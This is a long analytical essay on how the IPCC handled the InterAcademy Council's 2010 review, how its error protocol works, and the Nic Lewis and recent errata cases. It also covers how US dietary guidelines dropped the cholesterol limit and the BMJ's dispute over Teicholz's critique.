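Harold Shapiro, an economist and former president of Princeton University, chaired the InterAcademy Council's twelve-member committee. The committee met three times, in the Netherlands, Canada and Britain, and webcast parts of the first two meetings. Smaller groups heard from scientists in Brazil, China and the United States, and some members visited the IPCC's Secretariat in Geneva. The committee also sent a questionnaire to governments, IPCC scientists, scientific societies and the panel's critics, and put it online for anyone to answer. More than 400 people gave written or spoken evidence, in addition to those who took part in the meetings.

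The committee judged the IPCC's procedures, management and communication, but did not examine climate science or whether the IPCC had represented it correctly. Its verdict that the process "has been successful overall" is therefore about how the IPCC works and does not prove that the 2007 findings were right. On whether they were right, Shapiro's preface relied on PBL and the US National Research Council.

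The committee's terms of reference included reviewing how the IPCC corrects errors found after publication, yet none of its recommendations sets out a correction procedure. The committee suggested that a new executive committee could approve minor corrections, and it wanted faster replies to critics. The IPCC worked out the rest itself in the error protocol it adopted in 2011.

### How independent was it?

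The IPCC was one of the two bodies that commissioned the InterAcademy Council's review. The UN Environment Programme, one of the IPCC's two parent organisations, signed a $950,000 contract for it. The other parent, the World Meteorological Organization, also contributed funding, as did seven of the IPCC's member governments.

The InterAcademy Council's board, not the IPCC or the UN, appointed the review committee from candidates nominated by national academies. One of the twelve members, the Nobel laureate Mario Molina, had been an author of the IPCC's 2007 report. Twelve outside experts reviewed the committee's draft, and two scientists from the Council's board checked that the committee had dealt with their comments. The IPCC publishes every review comment and reply, which allowed the committee to reconstruct the glacier failure. The Council keeps its review confidential, so nobody can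 check the committee's work in the same way.

The committee listened to critics, including Roger Pielke Jr., who spoke at the American meeting. The climate scientist John Christy told members that chapters do not always cite views their Lead Authors disagree with, and the committee recommended that authors document the range of views they had considered. It was also willing to embarrass Pachauri, who had asked for the review and was already in his second term as chair. It thought twelve years, the maximum under the rules, was too long for anyone to chair the IPCC, and it warned that leaders who strayed into advocating policies could only hurt the panel's credibility.

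The committee's members seem to have judged freely. The arrangement was weaker when it came to adopting reforms, because the committee could only recommend them. The IPCC's member governments, advised by the leaders whom the committee had criticised, decided which ones to accept.

### High confidence in statements too vague to refute

The committee's most original finding concerned the way authors expressed uncertainty. The three Working Groups had used three different scales in 2007:

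- Working Group I mostly used a likelihood scale, which gives the probability of a defined outcome. "Very likely", for example, meant more than 90%.
- Working Group II mostly used a confidence scale, which gives the chance that a finding is correct.
- Working Group III used only a level-of-understanding scale, which describes in words how much evidence there is and how far experts agree.

Working Group II's Summary for Policymakers contained 71 conclusions about future impacts, and many of them gave neither a date nor a climate scenario. One stated with high confidence that Central and Eastern Europe would have less summer rain and more water stress, greater health risks from heatwaves, less productive forests and more frequent peatland fires. "High confidence" meant an eight in ten chance of being right, which authors can only assign if they know what would make the statement wrong. This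 one had no deadline and did not specify how much warming it assumed or whether people would adapt, so in almost any future it would be true at some time and under some conditions. The committee concluded that confidence ratings on statements like this have "little substantive value", and that readers had wrongly taken them for real findings.

The committee also suggested that this happened because authors apparently felt they had to fill the summary with high-confidence statements, and the easiest way to raise confidence in a claim is to make it less specific. A statement that nobody can refute will never need an erratum, so if a panel is judged by its errors, its authors could improve its record by writing more vaguely.

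As a remedy, the committee recommended that every Working Group use the level-of-understanding scale in its summaries. Authors could add probabilities, but only for well-defined outcomes with enough evidence, and they should record how they arrived at each rating. The scale would have shown how little evidence supported the warning about African harvests, but it may not have prevented vague statements. The committee quoted a Working Group III conclusion, rated "high agreement, much evidence", that government support is important for developing new technology. That conclusion is as hard to refute as the statement about European summers, although it had no probability attached.

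### What the IPCC did with the advice

At Busan in October 2010, governments agreed to act at once on some points, including guidance on uncertainty, grey literature and potential errors, according to IISD. They passed the harder questions to four task groups. Governments took the resulting decisions at two sessions in 2011 and one in June 2012, according to a paper the IPCC (2026) prepared for a later review.

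| Recommendation | What the IPCC did |
|---|---|
| An executive committee with three outside members | Changed: set up the committee in May 2011, but without the outsiders |
| An executive director to lead the Secretariat | Declined: a Secretary still leads it |
| Stronger Review Editors | Partly adopted: revised the report procedures in November 2011, but their selection and duties were still under discussion in 2026 |
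| Targeted replies to reviewers | Apparently not adopted: the 2026 paper lists no such change |
| One scale for uncertainty in every summary | Changed: issued common guidance, but with two scales |
| Conflict-of-interest rules | Adopted: procedures and a disclosure form in November 2011, a working method in June 2012 |
| A communications plan | Adopted in June 2012 |

The Executive Committee was meant to act for the IPCC between sessions of its member governments, which met about once a year. The Bureau, the IPCC's elected scientific leadership, also met too seldom to do this. An informal team held monthly discussions, but others sometimes ignored or overturned its decisions. When the glacier story broke, no group had the authority to respond. The Executive Committee had met 138 times by early 2026, roughly nine times a year, which is often enough to act between sessions.

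However, the InterAcademy Council committee had also wanted the Executive Committee to include three independent members, including people from outside climate science, to make its decisions more credible. The IPCC instead filled this body, which acts for it between sessions, entirely with its own office-holders. Governments elect these office-holders and may have doubted that an outsider would have the same mandate.

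The executive director would have been a senior scientist, equal in rank to the Working Group Co-chairs and able to speak for the IPCC. The committee also thought the director could review disclosure forms and rule on conflicts of interest. The governments instead kept the existing post of Secretary and approved new terms of reference for the Secretariat in 2012.

The committee asked the IPCC only to "encourage" Review Editors to use the authority they already had. It admitted that this would not make the review fully independent, because the Co-chairs responsible for a report also choose the people who check it. At the US National Research Council, a separate group of about 30 academy members oversees review and reports to the governing board. The committee discussed copying that model or hiring an international scientific body, but it was unsure who had the standing and capacity to do the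 work and made no recommendation.

The proposal for targeted replies also came from the National Research Council. Soon after the comments arrived, Review Editors would write a summary of the most important ones. Authors would then answer those in detail, give short replies to other comments of substance, and ignore corrections of style. In the Asia chapter, such a summary could have separated Hayley Fowler's remark about growing glaciers from the trivial corrections, but only if a Review Editor had recognised that the remark mattered. In 2026, Bureau members were still looking for ways to cope with the growing number of comments.

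The guidance on uncertainty for the next assessment partly followed the committee's advice. It kept the word "confidence" but removed the odds attached to it. Authors rate confidence in words, according to the amount and quality of evidence and the degree of agreement, and use a separate likelihood scale for probabilities. The guidance no longer had them give a vague sentence an eight in ten chance of being right, though readers could still mistake the confidence label for a probability.

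The conflict-of-interest rules were new. In 2010 the IPCC had no such policy for its leaders or authors, although critics had questioned Pachauri's work as an adviser to energy companies. The committee did not investigate those claims. It defined a conflict as an interest, usually financial, that a person's work on the report could directly affect. The committee distinguished this from a strong opinion, which a panel can balance by appointing people who disagree.

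In 2005 the IPCC had already paid consultants for a communications strategy that included a process for answering the media in a suitable tone. The IPCC's leaders blamed their slow response to the glacier story on a vacant communications post and on the teams behind the 2007 report having already disbanded. A press office cannot solve the second problem, since an error may surface when nobody who wrote the text is still working for the panel.

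### Whether the reforms worked

The IPCC's preparations for its 2026 review offer a partial test of the 2010–2012 reforms. The Secretariat collected comments from Executive Committee and Bureau members on rules that had been hard to apply, and several concern those reforms. Edvin Aldrian, a Bureau member, mentioned gaps in quality control and said that chapters still apply the uncertainty guidelines inconsistently. Sonia Seneviratne and Diana Ürge-Vorsatz complained that Working Groups handle conflicts of interest differently, so people in similar positions are treated differently. Others did not know what happens after someone declares an interest on the form.

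These are individual complaints from an exercise that asked people to name problems. They suggest that the IPCC found it easier to adopt rules than to apply them evenly, but they don't show whether reports now contain fewer errors. To find out, someone would have to repeat PBL's audit on a later volume, using the same definitions.

### The 2026 review of the principles

The IPCC's principles require governments to review them at least every five years. Governments began a review in 2020, but the pandemic forced meetings online, and in 2021 they postponed the review until they could discuss it in person. They did not return to it until March 2026, at their 64th session in Bangkok.

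In February the Bureau had chosen twelve priority topics from the comments. Three were the criteria for selecting authors, who selects them, and the status of chapter scientists, who assist the author teams. The others were Indigenous and local knowledge, Review Editors, the duties of the IPCC's leaders and of the support units, the participation of developing countries, the IPCC's carbon footprint, artificial intelligence, copyright, and conflicts of interest.

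Members noted that the number of Review Editors varied without clear reason and that some came from the same countries or institutions as the authors they were checking. This is a milder version of the independence problem that the committee had left open in 2010. Members also disagreed about when people should submit conflict-of-interest forms. Some wanted them at nomination, because finding a conflict after choosing a team means rebuilding the team. Others objected that there are thousands of nominees, and that early forms could deter experts from developing countries or exclude people because of the sector they work in.

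The error protocol was not among the twelve. Germany had complained that the IPCC does not publish errors consistently across its reports, and had said that a government that submits a correction should be told if the IPCC changes it. The paper lists both points among the topics not to forward to governments and gives no reason, though it does for many other topics on that list. The Chair, Jim Skea, later proposed in writing a small wording change to make minor corrections easier, but the Bureau never discussed it as a group. Leaving out Germany's points seems a mistake, because both concern disclosure, which was the IPCC's weakest stage in 2010.

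Skea had hoped for a practical result. Executive Committee minutes published by the IPCC (2026) mention a possible task group led by two countries. In Bangkok, Germany, Brazil, Russia and many others supported a task group, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's detailed report, *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026). India thought it was too early for one because governments had not yet agreed on the issues. Saudi Arabia refused to use the Bureau's list as a starting point and wanted the Secretariat to compile every government's proposals for the next session. The IPCC's legal officer advised that changes in practice or guidance could deal with all the topics, though an amendment would work better for conflicts of interest.

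A smaller group, led by delegates from Egypt and Ireland, could not agree on whether or when to create the task group. Saudi Arabia, India and Kenya also objected to a draft sentence calling the existing rules robust. Colombia proposed declaring the review finished until 2031, and Saudi Arabia replied that the review had only just begun. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported no remarks about the error protocol from this debate.

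The final text, in the IPCC's *Decisions adopted by the Panel* (2026), commits governments only to consider the review "at future sessions, as appropriate". It sets no deadline and creates no task group. It acknowledges that the paper containing the Bureau's list and the comments may be useful in a review, which keeps Germany's complaints on file. The governments had also failed to agree on a timetable for the next assessment and left that, along with the next budget, for their 65th session. France wanted the review finished at that session too, but India and Saudi Arabia opposed any time limit.

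## The IPCC's error protocol, step by step

The InterAcademy Council's committee left the details of a correction procedure to the IPCC, which already had a draft. The Co-chairs of Working Group II, whose volume contained the glacier passage, had written that draft after the Bureau discussed the subject in May 2010. Governments took note of it (IPCC 2010) at Busan that October, adopted a longer version at Abu Dhabi in May 2011, and amended that version at Batumi, Georgia, in October 2013.

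The amended text, IPCC (2013), is a decision tree. At each step, particular officials or scientists answer a question, and their answer determines who handles the claim next.

### Which errors qualify

Anyone can report an error, but the protocol covers only errors of fact or accuracy that the authors could have avoided with the information available at the time. Claimants can't ask for a change because of a difference of opinion with the authors, a new interpretation of the evidence, or research that appeared after the literature cut-off date. They can bring in sources that the report did not cite, but only if those sources bear directly on an error of fact.

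Cogley and his colleagues could have used this procedure against the glacier passage, because the sources they relied on, though not cited by the IPCC, showed that the printed area was wrong. A critic who thought that the IPCC's authors had read the right papers but weighed them badly could not use it unless the bad weighing had produced a factual mistake. The protocol covers "complicated issues of sourcing, interpretation, analysis, or assessment" only where they arise from an error of fact or accuracy.

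### The first decision

A person who suspects an error in an IPCC report emails the Secretariat in Geneva. The IPCC's *Error Protocol* web page lists the details to include, which are the person's name, telephone number, organisation and country, and the chapter, page and line of the suspected error. Secretariat staff enter the claim in an internal tracking system, acknowledge it, and forward it to the current Co-chairs of the relevant Working Group.

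The Co-chairs and their Working Group's Bureau then decide whether the claim warrants action. They may consult the previous Co-chairs or the chapter's Coordinating Lead Authors. If they all agree that it does not warrant action, the Secretariat tells the claimant and closes the case. The Co-chairs and Bureau have no deadline for this decision and do not have to write down their reasons. If they think the claim has merit, or if they disagree among themselves, they must ask the Coordinating Lead Authors whether the text contains an error.

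According to an IPCC fact sheet from January 2024, a disagreement over whether to act goes to an independent committee, but under the protocol itself the authors give their views first.

### When the authors accept the error

The Working Group's Technical Support Unit corrects typographical errors itself. For anything more serious, the Coordinating Lead Authors write an erratum, the Working Group's Bureau approves it, and the Secretariat posts it and informs the person who reported the error.

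If the authors lack the expertise, the Co-chairs and the Bureau appoint a Review Team of at least two outside experts and at least one of the chapter's authors. The team has two months to propose an erratum. The glacier passage would probably have gone to a Review Team, since the Asia chapter needed a glaciologist. The process might have taken as long as the 72 days between Raina's paper and the IPCC's statement of regret, but it would have produced a corrected text.

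### When the authors deny it

If the authors see no error, they explain why in a short document. The Co-chairs then appoint an Initial Review Group of two Bureau members and at least one author from the current assessment or an expert who did not help draft the chapter. If this group agrees with the authors, the authors have two months to write a fuller explanation. The Bureau then approves it, and the Secretariat closes the case.

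If the group finds an error, the Bureau tries to persuade the authors. If that fails, the IPCC's chair appoints an Independent Review Committee of at least three experts. No member can have drafted the chapter, or served as an author or Bureau member in either the disputed assessment or the current one. The committee has two months to explain why the text is correct or propose a course of action.

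The 2010 proposal set much shorter deadlines for these stages:

| Stage | Proposal of October 2010 | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| Appoint the Initial Review Group | 2 weeks | 2 months |
| Initial Review Group reports | 2 weeks | 2 months |
| Appoint the Independent Review Committee | 1 month | 2 months |
| Independent Review Committee reports | 1 month | 2 months |
| Total | about 3 months | about 8 months |

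The whole process would take longer than eight months, because the first decision, the authors' initial reply, the Bureau's attempt to reach agreement and the final approvals have no deadlines.

Even after the Independent Review Committee finds an error, the authors and the Bureau have to agree to an erratum. If they don't agree, the chair and the Co-chairs write a "Contested Erratum", which the chair signs and the IPCC posts on its website. It describes the claimed error and explains that the dispute can't be settled until the panel reassesses the subject. The authors can therefore prevent the panel from conceding an error that the committee has found, but they can't keep the claim from being published. The IPCC page that collects all its errata lists no Contested Erratum.

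### Errors in a Summary for Policymakers

Correcting a Summary for Policymakers takes extra steps because governments have approved its wording. If the error comes from a chapter, the chapter's authors must correct it there first. The Co-chairs who led the original Working Group then write an erratum for the summary with the relevant chapter authors. Once the Working Group's current Bureau approves the erratum, it goes to the governments for a decision, which they can delegate to the Executive Committee. For a Synthesis Report, the IPCC's chair and full Bureau take the place of the Co-chairs and the Working Group's Bureau.

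The IPCC (2022) used the quick route for the summary of its mitigation report, the volume on ways of cutting emissions. On 16 May 2022, a month after governments approved the summary, the Secretary, Abdalah Mokssit, wrote to them about nine errors. They had until 20 May to object to the Executive Committee approving the corrections, and he would treat silence as consent. He wanted the text ready for printing. Most of the corrections were small, but one restored a missing minus sign in the cost of storing carbon dioxide in soil. The approved summary gave a range of $45 to $100 a tonne. The correct range starts at minus $45, so some of this storage would save money.

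A later claim came from an outside reader of the 2023 Synthesis Report, who objected to a sentence that listed Indigenous Peoples among "actors in civil society, including businesses, youth, women". The reader said that Indigenous Peoples are not part of civil society and asked the IPCC to delete the word "including". The chair decided that the change was not typographical, so it went to the former chair and Co-chairs, then to the Bureau, and finally to every government. Governments had 15 days to object (Mokssit, 2024). The IPCC's *Errata in Climate Change 2023* (2024), dated 25 April, contains only this correction.

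### Nic Lewis's claim about climate sensitivity

The protocol was two months old when Nic Lewis submitted a claim that the climate scientist Judith Curry took to be its first test. Lewis had co-written a 2010 paper disputing earlier research on Antarctic temperatures. He had asked a senior official at Britain's Met Office why she thought a low value for climate sensitivity (the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide) had been ruled out. She referred him to the IPCC's 2007 report, and he began checking the studies behind its figure comparing estimates.

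According to *Nic Lewis on IPCC Climate Sensitivity* (2011), a post on Climate Audit, a blog critical of the panel, Lewis found that the IPCC had altered one study's result. The study, by Piers Forster and Jonathan Gregory, used observations to estimate Y, the extra heat the Earth sheds for each degree of warming. Climate sensitivity, S, equals F divided by Y, where F is the heating effect of doubled carbon dioxide. Because Y is the divisor, a symmetrical range for Y becomes a lopsided range for S, with a long tail of high values.

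The IPCC had restated this result in Bayesian terms. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a set of probabilities chosen before looking at the data, and then updates it. Forster and Gregory's method was roughly equivalent to starting with all values of Y equally likely, but the IPCC started with all values of S equally likely. A flat prior for Y implies a prior for S proportional to 1/S². Switching to a flat prior for S therefore multiplies each probability by S² before rescaling. This makes a sensitivity of 6 °C four times as likely, relative to 3 °C, as it was in the original study.

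Lewis called the altered curve "distorted and misleading". He argued that the IPCC had given no statistical justification for the change, although the chapter did tell readers that it used uniform priors for sensitivity unless it said otherwise. A reviewer, Michael Mann, had warned the authors that uniform priors could largely determine the upper limit on sensitivity. They answered one of his comments with "Noted" and another by saying that the studies in question used several lines of evidence, so the prior had only a marginal influence. Lewis thought Mann was instead worried that a prior with a fixed maximum would exclude very high sensitivities.

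Lewis sent his complaint to the chapter's authors, and Gabriele Hegerl, one of the two Coordinating Lead Authors, passed it to the Co-chairs of Working Group I at the time. Curry published Lewis's account of this in *IPCC's new protocol for addressing possible errors* in July 2011. She thought the process looked thorough but not quick. One of her readers predicted that the panel would rule that the claim was a disagreement, not an error.

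The IPCC does not appear to have published any ruling. It last updated the errata for the 2007 physical science volume on 15 June 2012, eleven months after Hegerl forwarded the claim. That was enough time to complete the protocol's steps for disputed claims if everyone met the deadlines. The IPCC's *Errata* (2012) has no entry for the figure. The closest entry corrects the caption of a table of sensitivity estimates, changing what it says about the prior each study used. The IPCC gave no reason for that change, so it is unclear whether it had anything to do with Lewis. An outsider cannot tell whether the Co-chairs dismissed the claim at the start or a review group rejected it later.

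There was a reasonable case for rejecting Lewis's claim, since statisticians disagree about priors and the protocol excludes differences of opinion. But readers would expect a curve attributed to Forster and Gregory to show what they had published, and whether it did is a question of fact. The 2010 proposal would have suited Lewis better because it covered errors "in representing the underlying science", words that the adopted text omits. The proposal also barred using the protocol for "a change in opinion", which the adopted text changes to a difference of opinion with the authors.

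Lewis later co-wrote a report on climate sensitivity for the Global Warming Policy Foundation, a British group that criticises climate policy. Forster replied in *Comments on the GWPF climate sensitivity report*, citing evidence that the report's methods gave results that were too low. He added that even its best estimates implied about 3 °C of warming by 2100 if emissions continued on their existing course. His reply did not settle whether the 2007 figure misrepresented his own study.

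### The errata of the 2021–2023 reports

The latest assessment has generated far more corrections than the 2007 one, partly because the IPCC now lists changes that its staff and authors make while preparing the final version.

| Report | Latest errata | What the IPCC has corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Physical science (2021) | 7 October 2025 | About 180 entries by July 2022, seven of them in the Summary for Policymakers |
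| Impacts (2022) | 30 April 2024 | Includes separate files for seven figures |
| Mitigation (2022) | 28 May 2025 | At least 15 entries for the Summary for Policymakers by March 2023, and many more for the chapters |
| Synthesis (2023) | 15 July 2024 | One word by April 2024 |

The IPCC's *Errata* (2022) for the physical science volume sorts errors into three groups by when they were corrected. The IPCC made nearly all the corrections between the text that governments had accepted and the final version on the website, and only four after the final version went online. One error was still uncorrected. An infographic gave 30% for tropical cyclones at 4 °C of warming instead of 20%.

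Many entries fix references, labels or figures, but some reverse the meaning of a sentence. In two places the word "not" was missing before "lower". Another sentence said the Brazil Current would weaken, when models project that it will intensify. A unit conversion error made one range for past climates ten times too small. Other entries change the stated level of certainty. The claim that a major tropical wind system has widened since the 1980s went from "very likely" to "likely". In the Summary for Policymakers, the northward shift of peak cyclone intensity in the western North Pacific went from "likely" to "very likely".

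One of the seven corrections to that summary affected a headline statement, which lists the changes that grow with global warming. The original wording was unclear about which changes would happen only in some regions. The new wording applies "in some regions" to droughts and does not change the finding.

The most important correction in the mitigation report concerned how much people could cut emissions by changing what they use and consume. A supporting paragraph in the approved summary put the potential by 2050 at 40–70% "across all sectors". The IPCC's *Errata in Climate Change 2022* (2023) limits this to emissions from buildings, land transport and food, so anyone quoting the original sentence would have greatly overstated the potential. In the Technical Summary, the number of countries that had cut their emissions for more than ten years fell from at least 24 to at least 18. Elsewhere,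 the report had stated that very few of its scenarios came from individual studies, when around a fifth did. None of these corrections overturned a headline finding, but the one about consumption changed the scope of a figure that campaigners and officials could easily have used.

The IPCC seems to have applied its scope rule loosely to its own corrections, since two of them don't correct errors of fact. One changed "learning" know-how to "acquisition" of it, which the IPCC's 2022 letter to governments described as an improvement to readability. The other, in the mitigation report's Technical Summary, changed "pushback" from social movements against premium fares and a cycling ban to "legitimate concerns".

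The IPCC deleted a sentence from the physical science volume because the study behind it had missed the literature cut-off date. It also corrected the sensitivity of one climate model from 4.48 to 4.75 °C, because the paper it had relied on contained a mistake and a 2022 publication had given the right number. The panel could hardly have known this when the report was written, so under a strict reading of the protocol the error was unavoidable, but it was still sensible to correct it. The panel had already said in *Errors in publications cited by the Working Group II report* (2014), a statement about papers by the economist Richard Tol, that it would issue errata for some errors in the works it cites.

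These lists are useful correction logs, but they have gaps. The IPCC dates each version but not each entry, so finding out when a correction appeared means comparing versions, starting with the IPCC's *Errata* (2021) of 21 October for the physical science volume. Few entries give a reason, and none names the person who found the error. Insiders probably found most of the errors, given how many were corrected before the final version. *UN panel issues corrections for climate report* (2013), a news story, reports that insiders also found the errors behind six corrections to the 2013 summary on physical science. A long list is therefore a sign that the authors kept checking, but it doesn't show how many errors they missed.

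### The panel as its own judge

The panel's own officers decide each claim, and they must consult the people who wrote the disputed text. There are practical reasons for this. Authors know their sources and can often explain in minutes what an outsider would need days to reconstruct. They are also volunteers, and an open complaints system could take up much of their time. When PBL invited the public to report errors, it used two of the 40 submissions. Current officers can also have some distance from an old report, although some of them may have helped to lead it. They lack that distance when the report is recent, as with the mitigation summary.

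If the panel published every allegation on arrival, opponents acting in bad faith could also point to a long list of supposed errors that nobody had checked. The science writer Matt Ridley, who expects less warming than the IPCC does, took up Lewis's complaint before the panel had examined it, writing in *Nic Lewis’s discovery of a statistical alteration applied by the IPCC* that his own view "just got a strong boost". Some readers who commented on Curry's post wanted to abolish the IPCC.

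But the authors have an obvious interest in finding that they were right. In Lewis's case, Stephen McIntyre, who runs Climate Audit, pointed out that the chapter's two Coordinating Lead Authors had also co-written the study cited for the figure's method. Under the protocol, they would be the first to say whether the figure was wrong. Lewis also objected that a claimant cannot see or answer the panel's reasoning, so a mistake in its assessment of the claim could go unchallenged. He went too far in complaining that the process had no independent outside experts, because the Independent Review Committee consists of them. However, the chair chooses the committee, and a case reaches it only if the Co-chairs let the claim proceed. If the authors deny an error, the Initial Review Group must also have found one.

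The tracking system is internal, and the IPCC publishes errata but not rejected claims, so outsiders can't work out how many claims the panel receives, what share it upholds or how long it takes. Someone who questions a passage can't find out whether the authors have already answered the same claim. At Abu Dhabi, the IPCC's communications planners recommended telling the media and governments quickly when the panel is examining a possible error. That helps when an error causes a scandal, but most errors never reach the news.

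Protecting volunteers is a better reason to keep the first look at claims private than to keep the outcome private. Under the 2010 proposal, authors would have posted a short explanation on the IPCC's website whenever reviewers agreed that there was no error. The adopted protocol still requires the authors or the independent committee to write that explanation, but it doesn't require anyone to publish it. Publishing it would add little work, and the panel could give hostile critics much less to exploit by leaving out the claimant's name and waiting until the case was over. To publish reasons for claims dismissed at the first step, the Co-chairs would have to write a sentence or two, because nobody has to write anything about those claims now.

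## How nutrition committees change their advice

The IPCC publishes errata between its assessments, but official American dietary advice changes almost entirely through new editions of the Dietary Guidelines for Americans. A new edition replaces the old one every five years and seldom discusses whether the earlier advice was sound at the time.

### The five-year cycle

A 1990 law requires the Department of Agriculture and the Department of Health and Human Services to publish the dietary guidelines together at least every five years. The guidelines must reflect "the preponderance of the scientific and medical knowledge" at the time. According to *Dietary Guidelines for Americans*, a briefing for the US Congress by Agata Dabrowska (2016), they are the basis for school lunches and for food aid to mothers and infants, and all other federal advice on diet has to agree with them.

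Scientists from the two departments, with some outside help, reviewed the evidence for the first edition, published in 1980. Industry and scientific groups criticised the guidelines, and a Senate committee told the departments to set up an external panel. Nine nutrition scientists then reviewed the guidelines. The 1985 edition gave almost the same advice but was more widely accepted, so the outside review seems to have reassured critics.

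The departments have since made the outside review a regular stage. They appoint an advisory committee of experts in nutrition and medicine, who review the research, hold public meetings and send a scientific report to the heads of both departments. After the public has commented on the report, the departments write the guidelines. For some questions the committee uses systematic reviews, in which the reviewers decide in advance how to search for studies and which to accept. For others it relies on surveys of what Americans eat, models of possible diets or other bodies' reports. The 2015 committee held seven public meetings and produced a 571-page report. The departments received 29,000 written comments on it in 75 days and published the guidelines on 7 January 2016.

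The committee cannot make policy, and it normally dissolves after two years. The next committee looks for topics with new evidence, so it has no particular reason to check whether earlier committees misread the old evidence. This process works well for updating outdated statements, but it can also remove an avoidable error from the guidelines without acknowledging it.

Most of the advice does not change. Marion Nestle, a nutrition researcher who sat on the 1995 committee, has written that it "stays the same, year after year". Dietary cholesterol is one of the few cases where a committee withdrew a specific number that the public knew.

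### Dropping the limit on dietary cholesterol

For decades Americans were told to eat no more than 300 milligrams of cholesterol a day. A large egg contains about 200, so two eggs exceeded the limit. LSRO (2009), a report by a scientific review office, traced the limit to the American Heart Association. An egg industry body has put the report's summary online. In 1968 the association set the limit for patients with high blood cholesterol, based on several trials in which a modified diet, including less than 300 mg of cholesterol, lowered blood cholesterol in most of these patients. Two years later a commission working for the association extended the limit to everyone, aiming to halve the estimated 600 mg a day that the average American then ate.

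Three kinds of evidence linked dietary cholesterol to heart disease. Animals fed cholesterol developed clogged arteries, countries where people ate more of it had more heart disease, and volunteers who ate a lot of it had more cholesterol in their blood. Donald McNamara (2015) objected to each in *The Fifty Year Rehabilitation of the Egg*. Many of the animals were plant-eaters such as rabbits, which are far more sensitive to cholesterol than dogs. The comparisons between countries did not separate cholesterol from saturated fat, and meat and dairy products contain both. Some of the volunteers ate as many as six eggs a day for six weeks. McNamara also cited a 1999 study of more than 117,000 people, which found no difference in heart risk between those who ate one egg a week and those who ate one a day.

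McNamara had an interest in the outcome because he used to run the Egg Nutrition Center, which the egg industry set up to challenge the limit. Even so, he accepted that eggs raise blood cholesterol slightly, but argued that the rise did not matter because it affected both LDL cholesterol, which doctors associate with heart disease, and HDL cholesterol, which they associate with lower risk.

The 300 mg limit on dietary cholesterol seems to have been partly an avoidable error and partly advice that became outdated. In 1970 there was some evidence that eating less cholesterol helped patients, but the trials did not show that 300 mg was the right threshold for healthy people. The large studies of eggs and heart disease came later. A committee could have explained this in a paragraph when the advice changed.

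The Dietary Guidelines Advisory Committee (2015) dropped the limit on dietary cholesterol in three sentences. It recalled the old recommendation and explained that it would not repeat it because the evidence showed "no appreciable relationship between consumption of dietary cholesterol and serum cholesterol", meaning cholesterol in the blood. It described this finding as consistent with a 2013 report by the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology. The third sentence was "Cholesterol is not a nutrient of concern for overconsumption."

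But the two heart organisations had found "insufficient evidence to determine" whether eating less cholesterol lowers LDL, as McNamara quotes, whereas the committee reported that there was no appreciable effect. The committee also cited a second source, so it may have had other grounds, but it did not explain them. Its account of the heart organisations' report still looks like an avoidable error, because it had the report. At a public hearing in March 2015, Neal Barnard, a doctor who campaigns on diet, told the government that the committee had "made a scientific error on cholesterol", Newsday reported. In October, Kim Williams (2015), the president of the American College of Cardiology, wrote that there was "no scientific basis for liberalizing this guidance".

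The committee's reasoning about overconsumption was also weak. It counted a nutrient as overconsumed if many people exceeded some expert standard. For saturated fat, it used the limit in the 2010 guidelines and found that most Americans exceeded it. For cholesterol, it dropped the 2010 limit, so it had no standard to compare intake against. The committee also graded the strength of conclusions from its systematic reviews but not of those based on survey data, so readers could not see how sure it was of the latter.

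### Whether the public learned why

The departments agreed to drop the number, but they gave a different reason and almost opposite advice. The blog post *No limit on cholesterol?* quotes the final guidelines, in which the departments wrote that "adequate evidence is not available for a quantitative limit". They also warned that cholesterol still mattered and that people should eat "as little dietary cholesterol as possible" within a healthy diet. *2015-2020 U.S. Dietary Guidelines*, a commentary by the diet company Pritikin, reprints the passage and notes that it is not permission to eat unlimited eggs.

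The public therefore heard two explanations within a year. The committee said that dietary cholesterol had no appreciable effect on blood cholesterol, and the departments said that nobody knew how much was too much. The departments' explanation was closer to what the heart organisations had found. In effect it corrected the committee's overstatement, though the departments did not say so. Neither explanation addressed whether the old limit had been justified.

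The news spread long before the departments published the final guidelines. CNN (2015) traced the story to a bullet point on a slide shown at one of the committee's seven public meetings. ACP Internist's *Guidelines diminish cholesterol worries* (2015) warned doctors to expect patients who were confused about which foods were healthy and "why expert opinion keeps changing". When the guidelines came out, according to Food and Health Communications' *Comments on the 2015-2020 Dietary Guidelines for Americans*, people promoted the lack of a limit as a victory for the meat, dairy and egg industries, although the text still advised eating little cholesterol.

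The next advisory committee was more careful. Its 2020 draft conclusions included several on cholesterol, each graded for the strength of its evidence. United Egg Producers (2020), an industry group, found them mostly consistent with 2015, but worried that a new statement about children's diets would cause confusion. The statement covered diets low in both saturated fat and cholesterol, so it could not show the effect of cholesterol alone. Scientists still disagree. The journal article *Dietary Cholesterol Intake and Sources among U.S Adults* opens by stating that a high intake raises blood cholesterol, and describes the effect on heart disease in the general population as "actively debated".

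The advice on total fat changed more gradually. The 1990 edition of the guidelines suggested keeping fat to 30% of calories or less, and the 2005 edition allowed 20% to 35%. In 2015 the advisory committee recommended paying attention to the type of fat instead of the total, because people who replaced fat with carbohydrates did not lower their risk of heart disease. People who had followed the earlier advice might have wanted to know whether it had been a mistake. The American Heart Association's *The Facts on Fats*, a history of its recommendations over 50 years, presents the changes as evidence of the association's "consistency".

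### The BMJ's attack and its correction

On 23 September 2015 the medical journal BMJ published journalist Nina Teicholz's investigation of the advisory committee's report. Teicholz had written a book defending fat. Her main criticism was that the committee had not used systematic methods. She wrote that it had not defined how it chose or judged studies, and that it had picked seven review papers on saturated fat in an ad hoc way.

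Retraction Watch's *BMJ corrects controversial critique of US dietary guidelines report* (2015) reports that by late October the journal had already issued a clarification and agreed to correct a statement about saturated fat and deaths from heart disease. A consumer campaign group, the Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), then asked the journal to retract the whole article. CSPI's *Letter Requesting BMJ to Retract "Investigation"* (2015) listed 11 factual errors and left out interpretations the group considered biased. CSPI said more than 180 scientists had signed, although Teicholz's *Overview of BMJ Retraction Request* reports that 18 of them later withdrew.

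The BMJ sent the dispute to two outside experts, Lisa Bero of the University of Sydney and Mark Helfand of Oregon Health & Science University. The editors' questions included whether the main thrust of the article was sound and whether any points needed correcting (Helfand 2016). Both experts agreed with CSPI that the committee had described its methods, but they also saw problems with those methods and advised against retraction. Bero thought Teicholz's criticisms were "within the realm of scientific debate".

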